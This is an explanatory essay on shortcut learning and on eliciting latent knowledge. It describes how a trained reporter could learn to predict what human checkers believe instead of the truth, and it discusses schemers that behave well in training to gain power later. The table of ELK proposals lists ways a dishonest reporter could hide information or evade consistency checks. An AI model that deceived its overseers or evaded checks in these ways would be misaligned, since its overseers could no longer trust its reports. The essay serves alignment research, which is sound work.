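Some shortcuts never fail in training because the training examples are too short to expose them. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that must recognize strings in which a block of 0s comes before an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" makes no mistakes on these strings and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two blocks, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies. Repeating the short strings would not make the learner give up the shortcut, because the shortcut fits them as well as the correct rule does, so the switching point is infinite.

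The experiments used nested arithmetic expressions, with only the last digit of each result kept. One model wrote every intermediate step into a single text and could read all of it. A second, recursive model had the same architecture but opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both trained on calculations of up to 595 tokens and got nearly everything right at those lengths. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the first model's accuracy fell to 14.2 percent, where guessing gives 10 percent, while the recursive model's stayed at 99.6 percent. The recursive model fell to 76.4 percent only when calculations were more than five times the limit and some of its subproblems were also longer than any in training.

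To check that shortcuts caused the failures, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one test, the final answer in training always equaled a value from deep inside the calculation. After they broke this link, the model that read everything got 7 percent of answers right and gave the inner value 92.7 percent of the time. Across six such tests, this model followed the shortcut in 70 to 99 percent of cases, while the recursive model, which had no access to the shortcut, stayed at least 86 percent accurate.

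They also proved that a short enough rule must depend on irrelevant context. Suppose the right answer depends only on the text of the subproblem, and the learner finds a rule for the whole text that is shorter than any rule that fits the training answers from the subproblem alone. If the surroundings never affected the learned rule's answers, the learner could apply it to the subproblem alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. So for at least one subproblem from the training data, the learned rule must change its answer when the surroundings change.

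Hiding irrelevant text could also help an oversight model, just as showing only the first word of each answer would rule out the length rule in the quiz about capitals. But developers have to know which text is irrelevant. This is easy for the quiz, but much harder for a long argument in which any line might contain the mistake.

### Training a diverse set of models

Developers who do not know which features are shortcuts can train several models that fit the same data in different ways. Changing only the random seed does not produce such models. Shah and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble of independently trained networks still relied on the simplest feature.

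Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained several models together with a penalty for relying on the same features. For each training example, they computed the gradient of each model's output with respect to its input features, which indicates the features the model responds to. The penalty grows as two models' gradients become more aligned. Training minimizes the sum of all the models' prediction losses and the penalties for every pair.

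They tested the method on collages of four images, each of which predicted the label. In each test, only one of the four remained informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| Informative part | Ordinary training | With the diversity penalty | Trained with only that part informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
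| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph of an object | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Gains on more realistic images were modest. In a test of recognizing activities against unfamiliar backgrounds, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9 to 67.1 percent. These accuracies can be achieved only if someone can pick out the best model. Teney and colleagues stress that this choice requires information from outside the training data, such as a few labeled examples from the new setting or an expert's view of which features should matter.

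*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes a more direct approach, which suppresses the features a network learns early so that it can learn complex ones. Because the simple feature may be the right one, the method adjusts the suppression according to the error on new data. This works only if the shortcut fails on the new data.

### Letting a few labels decide

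In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. Every head must fit the training labels, but training also pushes the heads' predictions to be statistically independent on unlabeled examples from the setting where the model will be used. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answers. People then label the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right.

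In the main test, models classified the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. In training, every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Their method reached 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4 percent for their version of the 2021 gradient penalty. The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because each method had only two models or heads, while the gradient penalty works better with dozens and does not use unlabeled examples from the new setting.

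The method did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128, which is a more useful result for oversight. The formula for the switching point may explain why so few labels sufficed. A learner that trains on exceptions needs enough of them to outweigh the extra length of the longer rule. If the network has already learned both rules, the exceptions only have to show which one is right, and a single reliable label may be enough.

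*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the unlabeled examples. The method worked best when the shortcut and the intended rule agreed on half of them, because two independent yes-or-no rules with balanced answers agree half the time. A rival method, which rewards disagreement directly, worked best when the two rules disagreed on every unlabeled example. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the examples departed from its best case. If the rules agreed on all the unlabeled examples, neither method could do better than chance.

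The choice of network mattered too. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could design unlabeled data that made one architecture succeed and another perform at chance, then reverse the result with different data. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. The network's own preferences therefore still influence which alternative rule it finds, even when training encourages diversity.

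### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Developers often have data from several sources, and a shortcut may be more reliable in some than in others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses these differences to identify shortcuts. Suppose cows stand in green pastures in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the link between cows and their shape should stay the same. Ordinary training pools the pictures and loses the information about how the countries differ.

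"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example with three quantities, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both quantities is about 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first environment and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. Only the best prediction from X₁ alone, which is X₁ itself, has the same coefficient in both. Ordinary training would rely mostly on X₂, because it predicts Y more accurately, and would fail badly if something else began to influence X₂.

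Their method looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. In practice, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss when the output is rescaled)²]

If scaling a model's output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the model is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

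Later work found serious problems with the method. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems, and can generalize worse than ordinary training. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that when features depend on the input in nonlinear ways, a model can appear invariant and still fail badly in a new environment, unless the training environments cover the range of the features that vary.

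Even a perfect version could reject only shortcuts whose reliability varies between the training environments. If two firms each collected a set of questions about capitals, and the longer answer was correct 80 percent of the time in one set and 90 percent in the other, the method could detect that length was unreliable. It could not do so if the longer answer was always correct in both sets, because the length rule would then be invariant too.

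### Adding cases where the rules disagree

The most dependable remedy is to find cases where the candidate rules disagree and label them correctly. In the quiz about capitals, these are pairs in which the correct answer is short. Suppose the reward model starts from a language model for which the correctness rule is only 500 bits longer than the length rule. If about 110 of the 1,000 training pairs had a short correct answer, encoding the labels with the length rule would take about 0.5 bits per example, or 500 bits in total, and the two rules would tie. With a few more such pairs, the correctness rule would give the shorter total description.

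Developers can find such cases without having thought of the shortcut by using active learning, in which a model chooses the examples people label, usually those it is least certain about. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles. Labeling a blue square would show whether the task is about color or shape. The paper found that pretrained models tend to pick examples like this, such as objects in front of unusual backgrounds, and need up to five times fewer labels as a result. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. This is encouraging for oversight models, since most start from pretrained language models, but selecting examples by uncertainty can miss cases where the model is confidently wrong.

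These remedies all work only if someone can supply the right answer where the rules disagree. Lee and colleagues could choose between their model's heads because people can tell a waterbird from a landbird against any background. For a reward model, the response pairs on which the heads disagree would be good ones to send to raters, as long as the raters can judge them. But no number of human labels can provide evidence against the proxy "prefer the answer that a human checker would accept", because the labels record what human checkers accept.

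## Why predicting the human's answer may be shorter than answering truthfully

When no available label can separate the truth from what a human checker would accept, the learner's inductive bias determines whether it learns to answer truthfully or to predict the human's answer. If that bias favors short rules, the learner adopts whichever rule adds fewer bits to what the model already contains. There are good arguments that predicting the human adds fewer, even though answering truthfully may seem simpler.

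### Two reporters for the guarded diamond

In the thought experiment about the diamond, a predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and a reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. To compare possible reporters, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people who label the training data both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, each showing that one variable affects the probabilities of another. Anyone who observes a few of the variables can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest.

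The predictor and a person may use different variables. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator contains rules for converting the predictor's variables into the person's. To answer where the diamond is, it searches the points for the diamond, then picks the person's value that covers that location.

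A human simulator uses much less of the predictor's net. It takes the first part of the video, the planned actions and the forecast of the rest of the video, and predicts what a person who saw all three would conclude.

Suppose a thief plans to put a fake screen in front of the camera and then take the diamond. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor's location variables show it leaving the vault, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, because the forecast video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The two reporters give the same answers in the training scenes, where people could tell what had happened.

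### Why truthful answers look simpler

The optimistic view is that the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a truthful reporter (a "direct translator") only has to look up the answer and put it into words. A human simulator also has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. The direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator also needs everything people believe about how those concepts are related, such as how thieves behave and how often cameras fail.

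Developers could try to widen this advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs very few concepts, while a simulator for the same task still needs most of the human model, because almost anything a person knows could affect their conclusion.

Some invented figures show how much simpler the translator could be than the simulator. If a complete model of a person takes a billion bits, and defining each of 10,000 human concepts takes 100 bits, the translator needs a million bits and the simulator needs a thousand times as many. A translator that handles only one concept needs 100 bits. If these figures were realistic, an ordinary penalty on complexity, such as weight decay, would favor the truthful translator by a wide margin.

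### The count when the model already contains people

Christiano replies that the simulator may not need its own description of people. A predictor with a good enough model of the world can already predict what people do, including how they answer questions, so the simulator only has to point to the part of that model that represents a labeler's answer. The translator, however, has to add rules that connect ordinary language to the predictor's variables, and language contains a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

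Christiano supposed that the world model takes a trillion bits, and that a reporter needs either 1,000 more to point to the human answer or 10,000 more to translate into language. Both reporters need the world model, so its size does not affect the choice. The simulator is 9,000 bits shorter than the truthful reporter. A learner that halves a rule's prior probability for every extra bit would favor the simulator by 2^9,000 to 1.

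If the labels are perfect, both reporters fit all of them, so the gap stays at 9,000 bits however many examples there are. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real model. They show that the optimistic argument double-counts the bits needed to describe people when the world model already includes that description.

Language models are pretrained largely to predict what people write, including their answers to questions, so it is safe to assume that a reporter built on one already contains a model of how people answer. The predictor in the vault example was trained on camera footage and might contain less information about its labelers.

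### Mistakes in the labels

Labelers also make mistakes, some of them predictable. For example, they might regularly miss a certain kind of camera trick. A human simulator matches the mistaken labels, while a direct translator is marked wrong for answering truthfully. Random mistakes lower both reporters' accuracy on the labels equally.

Suppose 1.3 percent of yes-or-no labels contain predictable mistakes. The translator, unlike the simulator, has to record which labels these are, which takes about 0.1 bits per example. The table adds any such bits to each reporter's length, leaving out the world model. Its last two rows reverse Christiano's figures, so that translating takes 1,000 bits and simulating takes 10,000.

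| Situation | Translator, 10,000 examples | Simulator, 10,000 examples | Translator, 100,000 examples | Simulator, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator shorter, perfect labels | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Simulator shorter, predictable mistakes | 11,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator shorter, perfect labels | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Translator shorter, predictable mistakes | 2,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

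In the last row, the translator starts with an advantage of 9,000 bits and loses 0.1 bits of it with each example, so a learner that minimizes the total switches away from it after 90,000 examples. The switching point for shortcuts is calculated the same way, but here more data move the learner away from the intended rule. Better labels delay the switch but don't prevent it. With one predictable mistake in 10,000 labels, the translator loses about 0.0015 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 6 million examples.

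Christiano and colleagues give a rougher estimate of the margin for error. If a truthful reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, developers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But the reporter may need far more examples, because translation is likely to be long in the hardest cases. To collect a billion examples without a mistake, developers would need an error rate of about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues think this might be achievable with enough care, though taking that much care with every label could cost too much.

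They still treat mistakes as the smaller problem. If a learner would favor the translator when trained on perfect labels, it would probably still learn the translator from labels with very few mistakes. Perfect labels would not help a learner that favored the simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, has put more weight on mistakes. He expects them to be a serious problem for very capable systems, because the best possible predictor of the labels has to account for the person who produced them.

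Developers could have a more careful team correct the labelers' mistakes. Each correction would count against a reporter that simulates the original labelers, but not against one that simulates the careful team.

### When the AI's model outgrows the human's

Developers might try to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people. Christiano and colleagues argue that a harder problem would remain, because a simulator that learned its own model of people could still be shorter than a truthful reporter. They offer this as a counterexample to penalizing complexity.

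The simulator needs a description of the human model, a way to draw conclusions from it, and a way to extract the forecast video from the predictor. It uses nothing else from the predictor, so it stays about the same length however large the predictor becomes. The translator has to find the diamond among the predictor's own variables, and its rules for doing so may get longer as the predictor's model grows.

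Their example is a reporter that outputs how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translator needs a rule for recognizing which objects are people. If the predictor represents it as molecules, the translator also needs a rule for recognizing objects among the molecules. Representing it as atoms, or as fields, would require still more rules. With the earlier invented figures, the translator becomes longer than the billion-bit simulator once each of the 10,000 concepts takes more than 100,000 bits to define. For a reporter that covers a single concept, that one definition would have to exceed a billion bits, so narrowing the reporter raises the threshold but does not remove it.

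Christiano and colleagues also work through a version set in Conway's Game of Life. The predictor tracks every cell on the grid. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, while the simulator has to store how each object behaves.

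As the objects get larger, the translator grows faster than the simulator. Specifying a pattern in a 10-by-10 square takes up to 100 bits, and specifying one in a 1,000-by-1,000 square takes up to a million. But changing a rule of behavior from "five cells, moves diagonally" to "500,000 cells, moves diagonally" adds only about 17 bits. For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore likely to be shorter, even though it contains a complete model of how people in this world reason.

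### How realistic the counterexample is

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works no matter how the predictor reasons, so a counterexample only has to be possible. They concede that the example with layers of physics "isn't particularly realistic". The example is also limited because the physical world is only finitely complex. They don't think it very likely that AI systems will differ from people mainly by using a deeper theory of physics.

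They are more concerned about messy differences, where much of what a model computes matches no concept people would recognize. Large language models already give some grounds for this concern, since researchers can identify only some of the structure inside them. Translating such a model's computation into human concepts might be possible but still take a very long set of rules.

The Game of Life example depends on a predictor that tracks every cell and never groups cells into objects. Grouping them would save a lot of computation, and a predictor with its own variable for each object would need only a short translator. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many kinds of learners would form such variables. Christiano has said that he is not very confident that translation takes more bits, and that the correspondence between two good models of the same world may be simple.

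For today's language models, the version in which the simulator reuses existing knowledge of people seems the more serious threat, because it requires only that the model's prediction of what people would say be easier to find than its own conclusion about what is true. The model doesn't need to think in alien terms or be enormously larger than a human mind.

### Separating people's values from their mistakes

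The questions about the diamond have factual answers, so it is clear what counts as a labeler's mistake. This is less clear for reward models, which developers train on people's preferences. A rater who keeps choosing the longer of two answers may value detail, or may value accuracy and wrongly treat length as a sign of it, and the choices would be the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this problem. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, and it contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. An observer who already knows the whole policy π looks for a planner and a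 reward function that satisfy

p(R) = π

Every reward function is part of some solution, because one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs π. Watching the person for longer does not help, since the observer already knows everything the person would do. Whatever an AI system then did on the person's behalf, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behavior.

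Although a preference for simplicity resolves many no-free-lunch results, Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are among the shortest. The table applies these explanations to the rater.

| Explanation | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes a fixed set of choices, whatever the reward |
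| Greedy | To make exactly the choices the rater makes | Always takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid exactly those choices | Always takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |

Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

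Another explanation reverses the person's true values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose the rater wants accurate answers and is fairly good at choosing them. The reversed explanation is that the rater wants inaccurate answers and is very bad at choosing them. The two explanations differ in length by only a few bits, but an AI system that accepted the reversed one would work against what the rater values.

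These results assume a "reasonable" description language, in which the steps for constructing the absurd explanations add only a small number of bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and their assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that these cannot be learned from behavior alone.

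### The reply from physics

One critic objects that the same argument would work against physics. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions. An absurd alternative is to list every event that will ever happen in the initial conditions, leaving nothing for the laws to explain. This possibility seems a poor reason to stop looking for simple laws.

The critic's more important objection is to the conjecture. Human behavior is very complex, so a true explanation can also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If it is the shortest, the absurd explanations would have to contain it to produce the policy, and would all be slightly longer. The critic suspects for other reasons that simplicity is insufficient, but denies that the published arguments establish this.

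Armstrong answered that physicists are mainly trying to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy, and that more data help with this. But no amount of data settles how to then divide the policy into values and errors. He added that the true explanation implies how biased each of the person's actions is, while the absurd explanations make the bias the same for every action. The true explanation must therefore be longer, unless there is a short way to derive the biases from the policy, which no one has found.

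The critic is right that the case against the true explanation rests partly on an unproved conjecture. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it is close in length to the true one whether or not the conjecture holds. If the reversal added 10 bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would still favor the true values by about 1,000 to 1. But a slightly different description language could remove those 10 bits or make the reversed values shorter to describe, so the difference in length is an unreliable basis for deciding what someone wants.

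A reward model can learn the raters' policy without separating their values from their errors, and will then reproduce both. Developers who want scores that reflect only the values have to add an assumption about which choices were mistakes. The theorem applies less directly to reporters, because a reporter also has access to the predictor's internal state, which gives evidence about the diamond that does not come from human behavior.

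### Which goals are simplest

A similar argument applies to the goals an AI system might acquire in training. A schemer is a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A wide range of goals could motivate this, so a training process that favors simple goals could produce a schemer with a very simple one. A model that pursues the goal its developers specified must have that particular goal, which may be complex. On this argument, a preference for simplicity favors schemers.

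Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, tries to estimate the advantage. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this figure is probably much too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to appear honest. The estimate should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares this step to pointing at an entry in a numbered list. Pointing to entry 15 takes about 4 bits, and entry 125,355 takes about 17. Even if the list had 2^50 entries, an efficient code would need no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal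 would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Likewise, if a model already has one concept for what is true and another for what people would say, a reporter should need only tens of bits to point to either, so neither reporter would be much shorter than the other. Christiano's 9,000-bit gap arises because the translator has no single concept to point to and needs a set of rules instead. Even that gap is only about one part in 110 million of the trillion-bit world model. An exact penalty on description length would still pick the shorter reporter, but ordinary training may not be sensitive to such a small difference.

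Carlsmith has other doubts about the argument for schemers. A schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well, which would offset some of those saved by having a simpler goal. Strong selection for simple goals should also produce goals unrelated to training, such as maximizing hydrogen, and Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. The success of simple hypotheses in science does not carry over easily to goals, because there may be no true goal to match in the way a hypothesis can match the facts. Overall, Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small once a model understands the world well.

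## Penalties and training changes meant to favor the truthful reporter

If the human simulator's description is shorter than the direct translator's, or about the same length, developers can add a penalty on some other property to the training loss, as they do with weight decay. Each penalty acts as a different measure of simplicity. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty.

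Better feedback cannot replace a penalty on how the reporter works internally. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about systems that pursue their learned goal as well as possible under any change in conditions. If evaluators make mistakes in training that a learner could predict, every such system simulates the evaluators. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce a simulator. A penalty on the reporter's internal workings could make the method favor one of them. The proofs assume that the AI system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when translating between their descriptions is easy.

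### Computation time

In the quiz about capitals, the correctness rule had a much longer description than the length rule but ran faster. Christiano and colleagues consider whether the direct translator might likewise run faster than the human simulator. To answer whether a robber took the diamond, the human simulator has to work through everything a person would conclude from the video. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference, and a larger predictor does more inference, so the translator may have more to reuse.

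The penalty fails if people's conclusions are easy to simulate in the training scenes. Suppose the predictor has 10^13 variables and the translator has to check a tenth of them, which takes 10^12 steps. If simulating a person's reasoning about a typical scene takes 10^9 steps, the simulator is a thousand times faster. The penalty would favor the translator only if the simulator needed more than 10^12 steps.

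Harder questions do not automatically help. For example, if the robber leaves an encrypted note, neither reporter can read it. Developers need questions that are hard to answer from the video, easy for a reporter that can look up what happened, and still possible for labelers to answer confidently. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a dataset of such questions exists, so they considered this penalty much more promising than one on complexity.

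### Variables the predictor computes late

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last, after it has worked out the diamond's location. The translator reads the location, so it doesn't need the forecast. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, it could avoid the penalty by reading the predictor's inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

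Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The predictor works out the theft at step 40 of its computation and the rip at step 90. The translator can answer at step 40 that the diamond is gone, but the simulator can't give that answer until step 90, because a person watching the whole video would change their answer only on seeing the rip.

This penalty fails against a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and then steals it only if nobody can ever find out. By step 20, the predictor has computed that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it takes until step 60 to compute whether the robber steals it. A reporter could save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut makes no mistakes in the training scenes, where people are always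 right. With the careful robber, it wrongly answers "safe" 40 steps before the translator could answer correctly.

### Working with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might conclude that the diamond is in the room if the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a rule that would be meaningless in a predictor with a different internal layout. The simulator uses only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with, alongside the penalty on complexity.

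Suppose the simulator works with 2^20,000 predictors and the translator with 2^5,000. Using base-2 logarithms, the simulator's penalty is 15,000 bits larger than the translator's, which outweighs the simulator's advantage of having a description 9,000 bits shorter.

The simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other, so that it works with only one predictor. If a few simple laws generate the whole predictor, as in a simulation of physics, the description might take only 1,000 bits. If describing the predictor takes a trillion incompressible bits, the check adds at least as many bits as it saves. The objection therefore requires a predictor that takes an enormous amount of computation to run but has a short description. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor typically seems to be much more complex than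 its reporter, and they consider the penalty promising in that case.

### Inconsistency across inputs

A human simulator processes each scene separately, so its answers may form odd patterns across many scenes. For example, it might report tampering in one scene but not in an almost identical one where the tampering is slightly harder to see.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical pattern. Suppose the vault's defenses stop a robber 1 percent of the time, and its controls tamper with the camera 1 percent of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera, so it puts the probability of tampering under those plans at 49 percent. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does, so they still put it at 1 percent.

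Under these plans the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe thinks that tampering and a successful defense are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. The two reporters therefore give different answers on average:

| Answer, averaged over these plans | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 25% | 49% |
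| The diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 6% | 0.5% |

The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a successful defense somehow prevent each other, while the translator's answers correctly show no link between them. Developers could penalize unexplained correlations like the simulator's without knowing what the memory access does.

A dishonest reporter could start from the simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong. Running a huge predictor many times to do this would be slow, so it might instead use a model twice the size of the human model, which could find many of the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument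 for this objection "very far from watertight". They think some consistency check may well make the translator much faster than the dishonest reporter.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, invited the public to propose better strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every objection already published, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising one. A strategy could win even if a new objection defeated it.

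According to *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered. About 90 percent of submissions fell into the main families of proposals, and the judges had an objection to each family.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world cause only small changes in its answers. Suppose the robber raises the fake screen in 1 second on the first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so the video doesn't show it. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing such jumps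 would favor the translator.

It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is how much the predictor's activations change, but this fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences. Adding "not" would then change the activations slightly but the world they describe a great deal, so the translator's answers would jump more than the simulator's. The judges had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

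Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, as information bottlenecks do in some reward models. A separate model would write a summary that answers many questions but can't be used to reconstruct the video. The human simulator needs the video, so it should not be able to answer reliably from the summary. However, the compressing model could run the human simulator itself and store only what a person would believe. This summary could be shorter than any that supports translation, because it leaves out everything that people have no concept for.

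Compressing the state this way might take too much computation. The most direct method is to list every possible set of answers with the probability a person would give it, and 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible sets. The Alignment Research Center judges accepted that an approximation that takes little computation might not exist, and counted assuming that one does as a further pessimistic assumption. They expect the best compression in practice to translate in some places and simulate people in others.

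The remaining main proposals met similar objections:

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | How a dishonest reporter could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Only the translator answers differently about two scenes with identical videos | Use the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | Truthful answers carry information that the video lacks | Hide information in the choice of words, or in answers that people cannot check |
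| Charge for each of the predictor's variables that the reporter reads | The translator needs only the variables about the diamond | Read the variables that settle what people will believe, when there are fewer of them |
| Change one answer by editing the predictor's state, rerun the predictor, and check the other answers | Editing a real fact should have realistic effects | Treat a tiny edit as a coded message, and answer as a person told of the change would |
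| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Updating a translator slightly may take less than switching to simulating people | Simulate people whenever the predictor adds a new way of reasoning |

The last proposal resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it honest. The objection holds only if the predictor develops a new way of reasoning with no useful intermediate steps.

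### Making translation pay for itself

Before the prize, Christiano had proposed changing the prior, the probabilities a learner gives to rules before it sees any labels. In his earlier figures, a reporter needs N bits for a world model, plus either 1,000 bits to simulate the human answer or 10,000 to translate. The translator's 10,000 bits include information about language that the world model already contains, because the people in the world model know what words mean. Christiano proposed specifying the translation first and using it to work out part of the description of people.

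The model has two heads, one that translates and one that predicts what a person would answer. Training chooses the model in two stages:

- The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
- The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, but allows only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions. This takes N/2 − 10,000 bits.

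The saving in the second stage comes from ruling out possibilities. Choosing one of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. If only 4 of them pass a test that everyone knows about, choosing among those takes 2 bits, which saves 8. Most randomly specified people would not use words in the way the translating head does. If only one version in 2^10,000 makes the heads agree, the agreement test saves 10,000 bits. The total is

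(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

An ordinary human simulator also takes N + 1,000 bits, so the two-headed model has removed the simulator's 9,000-bit advantage but hasn't given the translator one. A stricter agreement test cannot save more, because the second stage could always make the heads agree by building a copy of the translating head into the world model, which takes about 10,000 bits.

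Evan Hubinger worked with Christiano on this proposal and found many problems with it. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he points out that a human simulator can use the second stage too. For example, it could require the world model to be logically consistent, which would rule out many versions and save bits. The two-headed model could add the same requirement, but the savings might overlap with those from the agreement test. If consistency already determines 3,000 bits of how people use words, the agreement test saves only 7,000 more, and the two-headed model ends up 3,000 bits longer than the simulator.

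Some of the simulator's tests would exploit details of the training data. Hubinger tried to prevent this by applying the agreement test to every possible input. People could not understand some of these inputs, so the test has to exempt questions they could not understand. A world model containing people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", then passes automatically. Such humans are simple to specify, so the test no longer rules out enough to offset the translation's added complexity. Hubinger considers this problem basically fatal to that version.

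### Two labeling processes

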